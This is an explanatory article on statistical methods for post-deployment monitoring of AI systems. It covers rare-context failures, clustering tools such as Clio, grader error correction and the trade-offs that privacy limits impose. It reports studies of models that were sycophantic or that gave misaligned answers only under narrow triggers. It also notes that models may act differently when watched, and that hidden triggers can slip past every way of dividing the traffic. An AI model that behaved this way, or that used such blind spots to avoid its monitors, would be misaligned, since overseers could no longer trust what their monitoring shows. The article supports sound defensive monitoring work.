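# Finding AI misbehavior concentrated in rare deployment contexts without drowning in false alarms

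## Why averages miss local misbehavior, and why checking every context raises false alarms

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves after release. For a chatbot or a coding agent, much of this work is counting conversations in which the system misbehaved, such as by flattering a user into a bad decision or writing code with a security hole. The simplest summary of those counts is one rate for all traffic. That rate can look low even when the model behaves badly in one language, tool setup or type of request that makes up a tiny share of its use. Computing a separate rate for each part of the traffic could expose this behavior, but each part contains few conversations, and among thousands of parts some will look bad by chance.

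A context is a describable part of a model's traffic, such as tax questions in Portuguese (the research literature often calls it a slice or subgroup). A grader is the person or model that decides whether a conversation contains misbehavior, and a flag is the grader's verdict that one does. An alarm is a report that a context as a whole has an unusually high rate of misbehavior. The background rate is the rate of flags to expect in a context with no unusual problem. It is seldom zero, because even a well-behaved model occasionally misbehaves and because graders make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces a background rate of 0.1% even if the model never misbehaves.

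### How a low overall rate can hide a bad context

The overall flag rate is an average of the rates in the separate contexts, weighted by each context's share of traffic. If one context has a share w and a flag rate r, and everything else runs at a background rate b, then

overall rate = b + w × (r − b)

Suppose the background flag rate is 0.1%, and one context that makes up 0.05% of traffic has a flag rate of 2%, twenty times the background. The overall rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.10095%. In a million conversations, that adds nine or ten flags to about 1,000. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 30 in either direction, so nobody watching the total would notice the increase.

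A harmless case from a real product shows the same arithmetic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI did not find its prevalence especially alarming. Only a later analysis, after GPT-5.4, connected the habit to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the rate per response was almost 80 times that of other traffic. OpenAI found that a training reward for the Nerdy personality had favored creature words. The habit also spread to responses without that setting, so a problem in one context can be an early sign of a wider one.

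More serious behavior is also unevenly spread. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in about 38,000 conversations where people had asked Claude models for personal advice. The grader flagged 9% of them overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophantic relationship advice made up fewer than two in a thousand of all 639,000 conversations in the sample. Guided by this breakdown, Anthropic wrote training scenarios modeled on the relationship conversations. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6, though the company could not tell how much of the drop came from the new training.

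*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used models to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to disempower users, for instance by confirming a delusion. The most common severe form, "severe reality distortion potential", appeared in 0.076% of conversations. With moderate cases and other forms included, the rate was around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A single rate for all conversations would therefore reflect software development more than any other topic.

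Both studies divided traffic into broad subjects, where the differences were large enough to stand out. Failures can be much narrower. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers gave three of these questions a fishing, seafood or maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary chat data mixed with insecure code. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned on the standard test, but 22.3% were when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

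*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small open models, this time after fine-tuning on well-behaved examples. Misalignment appeared mainly in the domain that matched the training data. One Llama model's misalignment rate on privacy questions was 31.2% after privacy training and 13% after safety training. In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the models on purpose-made data, so the results show that a failure can be this narrow, but not how often commercial models have one.

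Several local faults at once can also look like a general decline. Anthropic explained in April 2026 how three changes had made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating user reports in early March. At first, it had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback and could not reproduce the problem in its own tests.

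### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has one million graded conversations, divided into 2,000 contexts of 500 each. The flag rate is 0.1%, the background rate, in 1,980 ordinary contexts, 0.6% in ten others, and 2% in the remaining ten. The company can see how many flags each context has received but doesn't know which contexts are bad.

On average an ordinary context will have 0.5 flags, a 0.6% context will have 3 and a 2% context will have 10. The actual counts vary by chance. For events that are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson distribution describes this variation well: if the expected count is m, the probability of exactly k flags is

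P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

In practice, one persistent user can produce several flags, so high counts occur by chance somewhat more often than the formula predicts.

Over the whole million, the company should expect 1,120 flags: 990 from the ordinary contexts, 30 from the 0.6% contexts and 100 from the 2% contexts. The overall rate is 0.112%, compared with 0.1% if nothing were wrong. If the company knew the background rate exactly, it could notice the surplus of 120 flags, but it would not know where they came from. A slightly stricter grader or a shift in what people use the model for could move the total by as much.

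### Too little data in each context

Individual contexts have too little data for the company to estimate their rates accurately. The probability that an ordinary context has no flags is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so about 1,200 of the 1,980 ordinary contexts have a direct estimate (the rate computed from a context's own conversations alone) of zero. About 600 have one flag in 500 conversations, which gives an estimate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. Another 150 have two flags, which gives 0.4%. No ordinary context's direct estimate can equal the true rate of 0.1%, because that would require half a flag.

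The bad contexts are also hard to identify. A context with a true rate of 0.6% has a 42% chance of showing two flags or fewer, the same counts as hundreds of ordinary contexts.

Collecting more conversations reduces the noise slowly. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, its typical distance from the average, is the square root of the expected count. An ordinary context has an expected count of 0.5 flags, so its standard deviation is about 0.7, which is larger than the count itself. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about a tenth of its value, the company would need around 100 flags, and so around 100,000 conversations in that one context. Real rates can be even lower than this invented background rate. Sharma and colleagues found a rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential, at which a context of 500 conversations would contain an average of 0.38 cases.

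### Too many contexts to check

The company could stop trying to estimate each rate and ask only whether a context has more flags than chance would explain. The usual tool for this is the p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, present the American Statistical Association's informal definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is that the context is ordinary, and the summary is its number of flags. For a context with three flags the p-value is

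P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.014

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Two flags give a p-value of 0.09 and three give 0.014, so a company that follows this convention raises an alarm at three or more flags.

For one context, chosen in advance, this is a reasonable rule. But the company applies it 2,000 times, and 1.4% of 1,980 ordinary contexts is about 28 false alarms. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The full result for the invented example looks like this:

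| Flag rate in the context | Number of contexts | Average flags per context | Chance of three or more flags | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary) | 1,980 | 0.5 | 1.4% | about 28 |
| 0.6% | 10 | 3 | 58% | about 6 |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 99.7% | about 10 |

So nearly two thirds of the roughly 44 alarms are false. If all 2,000 contexts were ordinary, the company would still get about 29 alarms, so a long list of alarms does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

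In the invented example, about 25 ordinary contexts will have exactly three flags, along with about two bad ones. More than nine in ten contexts with the resulting p-value of 0.014 are therefore ordinary, because there were so many ordinary contexts to begin with. Reading that p-value as a 1.4% chance that the context is ordinary would be far off, and the statement that Wasserstein and Lazar present rules out this reading. The statement also warns that readers cannot draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran and how they selected the ones to report. A dashboard that lists the ten worst contexts without mentioning the other 1,990 does not meet that requirement.

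The company can raise its threshold, but this lowers power, the probability of raising an alarm when a context really is bad. Raising the threshold from three flags to five cuts the expected number of false alarms from 28 to 0.3. Power falls only from 99.7% to 97% for a 2% context, but it falls from 58% to 18% for a 0.6% context, so about eight of the ten go unnoticed. There are more principled ways to choose a threshold, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, but they are still limited by having only 500 conversations from a context.

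### The state of monitoring practice

In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops to learn what people who monitor deployed AI systems struggle with. The first two brought together 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts, and 157 people attended the third, held with the NIST AI Consortium. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published by Rao, Keller and colleagues in March 2026, combines notes from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. It covers six kinds of monitoring, from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its effects on society.

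The material consists of practitioners' opinions and excerpts from the literature, so it doesn't measure how many companies have a given problem. It also stops at June 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings on sycophancy and goblins. Still, many of the gaps are directly relevant to finding bad contexts. Attendees described a general lack of standards and guidelines for monitoring. They asked how to establish performance baselines, and said that monitors then need "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review. In the invented example, the baseline is the 0.1% background rate and the threshold is the three-flag rule. A company needs both to begin the calculation. One attendee called the measurement and recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." For example, a report might give a context's rate as 0.2% without saying that this means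 one flag in 500 conversations.

The trustworthy labels a company needs to check its grader are also often late, expensive or unavailable. Metrics differ so much between uses that one attendee saw no easy way to build shared monitoring tools, which makes it hard to compare thousands of contexts on one scale. Rao and colleagues also point out that the more detail a monitor reports, the greater the risk of exposing the people behind the conversations. Deceptive behavior is hard to detect too, since a model may act differently when it can tell that someone is watching.

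Attendees were also unsure what happens after monitoring turns up an anomaly. With 44 alarms, most of them false, somebody has to decide which ones to investigate and what evidence would show whether an alarm is real. One attendee asked how the statistics need to change when a system moves from development to production, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

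## How traffic is divided into contexts

The invented example started with traffic already sorted into 2,000 contexts of 500 conversations each. In practice the company has to define the contexts itself, and how it defines them affects which failures it can see. It can sort conversations by recorded metadata or by attributes that a model extracts from the text, or it can cluster similar conversations.

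### Metadata and extracted attributes

Metadata is information stored alongside a conversation, such as the time, the product, the model version or the user's country. It takes almost no work to use. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies its Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, describes counts by country and region based on users' IP addresses. Anthropic (2026) later began processing the Index's data in hourly samples. Product settings are also metadata. OpenAI connected its models' mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality by separating out the responses that used that setting.

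Metadata reveals little about what people discussed, though. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that early methods for finding weak spots in models often relied on metadata, which works only if somebody recorded the right categories. Some traffic has very little metadata. Requests through Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, carry nothing that links them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic could analyze them only as single prompt-response pairs in its January 2026 Economic Index report. No context in that data would correspond to a failure that appeared only late in a long session.

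A model can fill some of these gaps by answering a fixed question about every conversation. For the Economic Index, Claude judges whether a conversation is for work, coursework or personal use, and whether the task succeeded. The company can define such an attribute after the conversations have taken place, and the attribute can cover anything the text gives evidence of. But the answers contain errors. Anthropic tested its new attributes mainly for "directional accuracy", for instance whether tasks that Claude rates as more complex do tend to be more complex. It compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data.

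That standard suits comparisons between large groups better than small contexts. Suppose Portuguese tax questions are one of the contexts with a 2% flag rate in the invented example, and the model wrongly assigns one in 2,000 of all other conversations to that context. These errors add about 500 stray conversations to the 500 real ones, and the context's flag rate drops from 2% to about 1.05%.

Replacing the model that extracts the attributes can also move conversations between contexts. Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two reports. It had found earlier that different models can classify the same material differently, though the effects tended to be modest. A monitoring team that switches models should reclassify some old conversations with the new one, or it may mistake a change in classification for a change in behavior.

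### How crossing attributes empties the contexts

Narrow contexts usually come from combining attributes. In the invented example, the 2,000 contexts could be every combination of 20 languages and 100 topics. Here is what happens to the million conversations as the company adds attributes, if they are spread evenly:

| Attributes crossed | Contexts | Conversations in each | Flags expected at the background rate |
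|---|---|---|---|
| 20 languages | 20 | 50,000 | 50 |
| and 100 topics | 2,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| and 5 products | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| and 4 ranges of conversation length | 40,000 | 25 | 0.025 |

Real traffic is uneven, so many combinations have fewer conversations than this. If 1% of conversations are in Portuguese and 0.5% are about taxes, and the two are unrelated, only 50 in a million are Portuguese conversations about taxes. If a tenth of those use a particular product, only five in a million fit all three criteria.

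Dividing traffic more finely helps only if it separates the conversations where the failure occurs from the rest. For example, a context of 500 conversations with a 2% flag rate has 10 flags on average. Suppose it is split by product into five contexts of 100. If the failure affects all five products equally, each new context has two flags on average and a 32% chance of reaching three, compared with 99.7% for the undivided context. If the failure occurs in only one product, nearly all the flags fall in one context of 100 conversations, where the background rate predicts 0.1, so the failure stands out much more than it did before the split. The company doesn't know in advance which case applies.

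### How Clio forms clusters

Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to define. The best documented clustering system for chatbot traffic is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced as a way to study conversations without having people read them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

Clio starts by extracting attributes of each conversation, called facets. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. Others are a model's answers to questions about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request was. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku for this, with instructions to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asked, in broken English, how to "solve gpu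 consume" while fine-tuning a language model. Clio's summary described a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates, with similar summaries placed near each other. The embedding is based only on the summary, so the question used to produce the summary determines which conversations end up close together. For example, asking about the user's prompting style instead of the topic would produce quite different groups.

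Clio then divides the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. This reduces the total squared distance

Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the position of summary i and cᵢ is the center nearest to it. Flags appear nowhere in this formula, so the boundaries follow similarity of content, whether or not the model's behavior changes there. Tamkin and colleagues also describe conversations as a continuum rather than a set of well-separated groups, which means that many boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

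The number of clusters, k, can be in the many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse could occur without forming a distinct cluster. Accidental failures can also lack a distinct cluster, since a group of conversations much smaller than a typical cluster will usually be put in a cluster with other, similar conversations.

Next, a larger model names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. The GPU question fell into a cluster about technical guidance on developing large language models. Clio then builds a hierarchy by grouping neighboring clusters, having Claude propose broader categories, and assigning each cluster to the best fit. Two levels up, the GPU question belonged to "Explain concepts and solve problems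 across diverse fields", which is too vague to help much in locating a failure. Analysts can also color the clusters by another facet, such as language or a safety score, to see where particular values are common.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to leave out private details when summarizing conversations and describing clusters, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, with an assumed 100 conversations per cluster. At that cluster size, the background rate in the invented example would produce one flag for every ten clusters.

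### What the accuracy figures cover

To test whether Clio's clusters reflect the data, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio grouped the chats into small clusters without knowing the topics, then received the list and assigned each cluster to the best match. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 concerning subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the synthetic chats.

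These are good results for mapping broad subjects, but finding rare contexts is harder. The 20 topics averaged almost 1,000 chats each, and languages that are rare in real traffic were as common as English. The score also depends only on the broad topic, so if Clio scattered 50 Georgian questions about inheritance tax over six finance clusters, all 50 would still count as correct.

In a separate manual check of 5,904 assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. This does little harm, since it would lower a 2% flag rate only to about 1.94%. A failure with no cluster of its own is a bigger problem, and neither test measured how often that happens.

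Neither test covered judgments about the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the published accuracy figures for facets that judge what the model did or how the user felt, because the original tests covered only topics. This warning matters for monitoring because a company might want Clio to sort conversations directly by type of misbehavior.

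The appendix contains guidance that Anthropic wrote for three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, each of which used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. If a facet requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even without evidence. For example, if the facet is the user's attitude toward running, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still. Similarly, if a facet is for what went wrong and has no option for "nothing", the resulting clusters will describe problems in ordinary conversations. Anthropic recommends adding that option, or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged.

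The labels also tend to overstate problems. Clio's prompts encourage clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to name an issue when asked to characterize harms. A correct answer without hedging may be labeled "overconfidence", and legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". An alarming cluster name is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs.

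Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. One run may split a subject that another keeps whole, and differences in cluster size can reflect randomness in the model's summaries. A company that reclustered its traffic every week could not be sure that this week's context was the same as last week's. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, yet each goes into only one cluster. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and suggests using clusters to understand what each category contains. A monitoring team could follow this advice by using clustering to find contexts, writing a definition for each, and applying those definitions from then on.

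Even fixed questions need testing on the traffic they will be used on. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The researchers could not read the Claude conversations, so these errors were hard to catch.

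### Why privacy protection hides rare contexts

A minimum cluster size protects people because a description of a very small group can reveal who is in it. But it also removes contexts where a rare failure might be. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in a set of 3,000 synthetic conversations, clustered the conversations, and published summaries that quoted examples. Without protection, the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped all the measured leaks, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters, about two fifths of the total, had contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held a similarly small share of the conversations.

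Minimum sizes vary. The January 2026 Economic Index data required 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region. Anthropic grouped combinations of attributes that it had filtered out for privacy with conversations that Claude could not classify, and labeled both "not_classified". In the August 2026 studies, Anthropic dropped some small clusters and merged others. Merging keeps the conversations in the data but dilutes the failure. In the invented example, merging a context that has a 0.6% flag rate with nine ordinary ones gives 5,000 conversations with an average of 7.5 flags, compared with the 5 expected from the background rate. Chance alone typically moves a count of 5 by about 2.2, so the company would probably overlook the difference. If the context had a 2% flag rate instead, the merged group would average 14.5 flags and still stand out.

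Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. Before it released the three groups' data, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. With a higher minimum, only extremely widely used tools could show up in this way, if any did. The published data would then also omit any failure that occurs only with one uncommon tool.

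*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who plants conversations in a Clio-style system can make its summaries leak another user's private details, though Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical. *Urania* (2025) offers an alternative with stronger protection through differential privacy, which guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the published result. This limit also makes small groups hard to report, because each record in a group of five is a fifth of the group's data.

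These restrictions mainly affect outsiders. Anthropic skips the minimum sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to individual accounts, so a company's own safety team can examine contexts that independent researchers never see. But access doesn't solve the shortage of data. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

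### Searching for groups with many errors

Clio forms clusters without using errors. Slice discovery, developed mostly for image classifiers, uses errors from the start to look for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate their method, Domino, on a standard image model used to recognize cars. The model made 155 errors on 50,000 images. Looking through the errors by hand revealed no obvious pattern, and the images had no metadata for categories such as vintage cars.

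Domino first embeds the images with a model that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has a typical position in the embedding space, a typical correct label and a typical prediction, so images tend to be grouped together if they look alike and the classifier makes the same kind of mistake on them. Domino then looks for phrases whose embeddings lie close to each group. The phrases for one group suggested that the classifier missed cars photographed from the inside. Other groups contained race cars and police vehicles, and one had no discernible theme.

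To measure how much Domino misses, the researchers used models with known faults. They trained one to detect neckties on photos in which ties and glasses usually appeared together. Among people without ties, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall, but only 51.9% of the time for those with glasses. Domino found this group, and the ten examples it was most confident about all belonged to the group. Across thousands of such models, Domino did better than the other methods tested but still missed more than 60% of the coherent groups. *Domino* (2022), the original paper, leaves groups with only slightly raised error rates to future work.

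*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that adds some human judgment. An algorithm picks out errors that probably belong together, and an annotator checks whether they do. The paper tests this on errors in detecting toxic comments, where a model may do worse on comments about a particular demographic group. The most effective versions sent annotators the cases where the algorithm was least certain. On several groups, they reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the group-membership labels. People had already defined these groups, so the experiment is better evidence that the method saves labor than that it can find unknown kinds of failure.

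These methods are harder to apply to deployed chatbots. Image classifiers come with correct labels, while a chatbot's errors are known only through a grader's flags. In the invented example, almost nine in ten flags come from ordinary contexts, and a search through so many unrelated flags can easily turn up groups that formed by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats slice discovery methods as sources of candidates, to be tested separately from the search that proposed them.

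### What a failure needs in order to be visible

However traffic is divided, a failure is diluted within each context, just as a bad context is diluted in the overall rate. A context's flag rate is b + s × (r − b), where b is again the background rate, s is the share of the context's conversations in which the conditions for the failure hold, and r is the flag rate in those conversations. Flag rates differ between contexts only to the extent that s does. If the failure's conditions are equally common in every context, all contexts have the same flag rate, no matter how bad the failure is or how much data the company collects.

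Clusters based on topic can easily scatter the conversations in which a model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a format people can request for any subject. A facet for output format would group these conversations together, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

In the invented example, suppose the 500 conversations from a context with a 2% flag rate are instead split evenly among ten contexts, each of which also holds 450 ordinary conversations. Each of the ten then has a flag rate of 0.29%, or 1.45 flags on average, and an 18% chance of reaching three flags, compared with 99.7% for the original context. About two of the ten would raise an alarm, alongside roughly 28 false alarms from ordinary contexts. In those two, nine in ten conversations would have nothing to do with the failure.

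A failure is visible only if its flagged conversations share a feature that is recorded or can be extracted, and if traffic is divided by that feature or one that usually accompanies it. The resulting context also has to be large enough to contain several flags and to meet any minimum size set for privacy. No single division will meet these conditions for every failure, so a company has reason to keep several, such as by topic, product setting and output format, although each one adds more contexts to test. Someone who deliberately hides a failure can still choose a trigger that none of these divisions captures.

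## How grader errors and sampling choices distort the counts

Graders miss some bad conversations and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad conversations that a grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Both affect the flag rates a company compares, as does the choice of which conversations to grade.

### From flags to the true rate

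Call the share of conversations that are really bad the true rate. Some flags come from bad conversations that the grader catches and the rest from harmless ones that it misjudges, so

observed flag rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of conversations are bad and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The observed flag rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false.

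When misbehavior is this rare, the false positive rate affects the number of flags much more than recall does. If recall fell to 50%, the total would drop from 190 flags to 150, but if the false positive rate rose to 1%, harmless conversations alone would produce about 1,000.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

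This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed using it for models that grade other models. In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes false flags at MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools serve millions of teachers. A second model re-examined the 140,000 flags from six months of grading and failed to confirm 94% of them. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags were correct. The company rewrote its grading instructions to reserve flags for clear failures and chose a model separately for each type of failure. For most types, it also counted a flag only if three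 to five runs of the same grader all agreed. Afterward, 43 of 88 flags were correct. The graders still caught all 570 cases in a separate set of synthetic failures, but the company had designed those to be blatant, so the graders could have become worse at catching subtle failures.

### An alarm about nothing

A false positive rate that is the same in every context becomes part of the background rate. A grader that makes more mistakes in some contexts than in others is a more serious problem.

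In the invented example, suppose the grader's false positive rate is 0.1% in most contexts but 1% in crime fiction, where the model behaves perfectly but the grader mistakes villains' lines for real threats. The 500 crime fiction conversations produce five flags on average, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary context. Assuming a 0.1% false positive rate, the p-value for five flags is about 0.0002. The crime fiction context has an 88% chance of reaching the three-flag threshold and a 56% chance of reaching the five-flag threshold that cut chance alarms to 0.3.

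The model has done nothing wrong in this context, even though the context's flag rate really is ten times the background rate. Raising the threshold or collecting more data protects against false alarms caused by chance, but this one comes from the grader misreading fiction. With 5,000 conversations, the context would have about 50 flags where the background rate predicts five, so the alarm would look even more convincing. Running the grader several times may not help either, since every run could misread the fiction in the same way.

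Graders' accuracy varies between kinds of material. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend items from three catalogs and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether the items existed. Compared with 201 human judgments, the checking model was wrong about 2.3% of movies, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared graders with human annotators on whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. Agreement was typically above 85%, but notably lower and more variable in Igbo. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders agree with one another fairly well about visible features such as refusals, but poorly about cultural sensitivity. These figures don't give the false positive rate a company would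 need, because they either combine false positives with missed failures or measure only agreement. Accuracy may vary partly because, as Anthropic warned, models tend to give a verdict even when a conversation contains no evidence for one.

Applying a single Rogan–Gladen correction to every context leaves the false alarm in place. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the correction turns the crime fiction context's flag rate of 1% into an estimated true rate of 1%. The formula subtracts one constant from every context's flag rate and divides the result by another, so the contexts keep their order and the same ones stand out. The estimate for crime fiction falls to zero only if the company uses that context's own false positive rate of 1%.

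### What labels from one context cost

To measure a grader's false positive rate in a context, people have to label harmless conversations from that context. As a rule of thumb, if the grader makes no false positives on n harmless conversations, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 labels, and ruling out 0.2% takes 1,500, which is three times as many conversations as the context contains. Collecting 300 labels in each of the 2,000 contexts would mean 600,000 labels. At two minutes each, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

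Error rates estimated from a few labels are very uncertain. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a moderation system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the unknown-language rate ran from 5% to 45%. With so few items, a test would have had 80% power only if the system wrongly flagged almost half of the safe unknown-language items.

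Labels for measuring recall are less urgent than labels for measuring the false positive rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, an error of five percentage points in the estimated recall changes the corrected rate by about 6% of its value. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate changes it by 0.1 points, which is as large as the true rate itself. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove a similar result for their method, which keeps the grader's estimated error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. A version with separate error rates for different groups of conversations had up to roughly 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tested. They formed those groups by the grader's confidence, though, and a gain of this size would not make 2,000 separate calibrations feasible.

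Checking the flags behind each alarm takes much less work. In the invented example, the 44 or so alarms rest on about 210 flagged conversations, which one person could read in a day at two minutes each. If all five flags in the crime fiction context are false, the company can dismiss the alarm without estimating a false positive rate. In other contexts, some flags will be confirmed, and the company should compare their number with the background rate of confirmed flags, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of flags from all traffic. Otherwise it would be comparing confirmed flags with unconfirmed ones.

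### When the correction becomes unstable

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by recall minus the false positive rate. This difference is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. If the difference is 0.2, dividing by it multiplies any error in the observed flag rate by five.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated a grader with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by the difference between those two rates, gave confidence intervals roughly ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives. These included a form of prediction-powered inference, which avoids the division by using the grader's average error on human-labeled cases to adjust its overall average. On real data about which chatbot answers people preferred, the Rogan–Gladen intervals spanned 76%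 to 96% of the range from 0 to 1, compared with 27% to 30% for the better methods. However, the simulated true rates were all between 10% and 90%, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods would handle rare misbehavior.

Correcting for grader errors is still worthwhile when enough labels exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that significance tests on uncorrected grades could produce many false positives, while tests with a prediction-powered correction kept their error rates close to the intended level.

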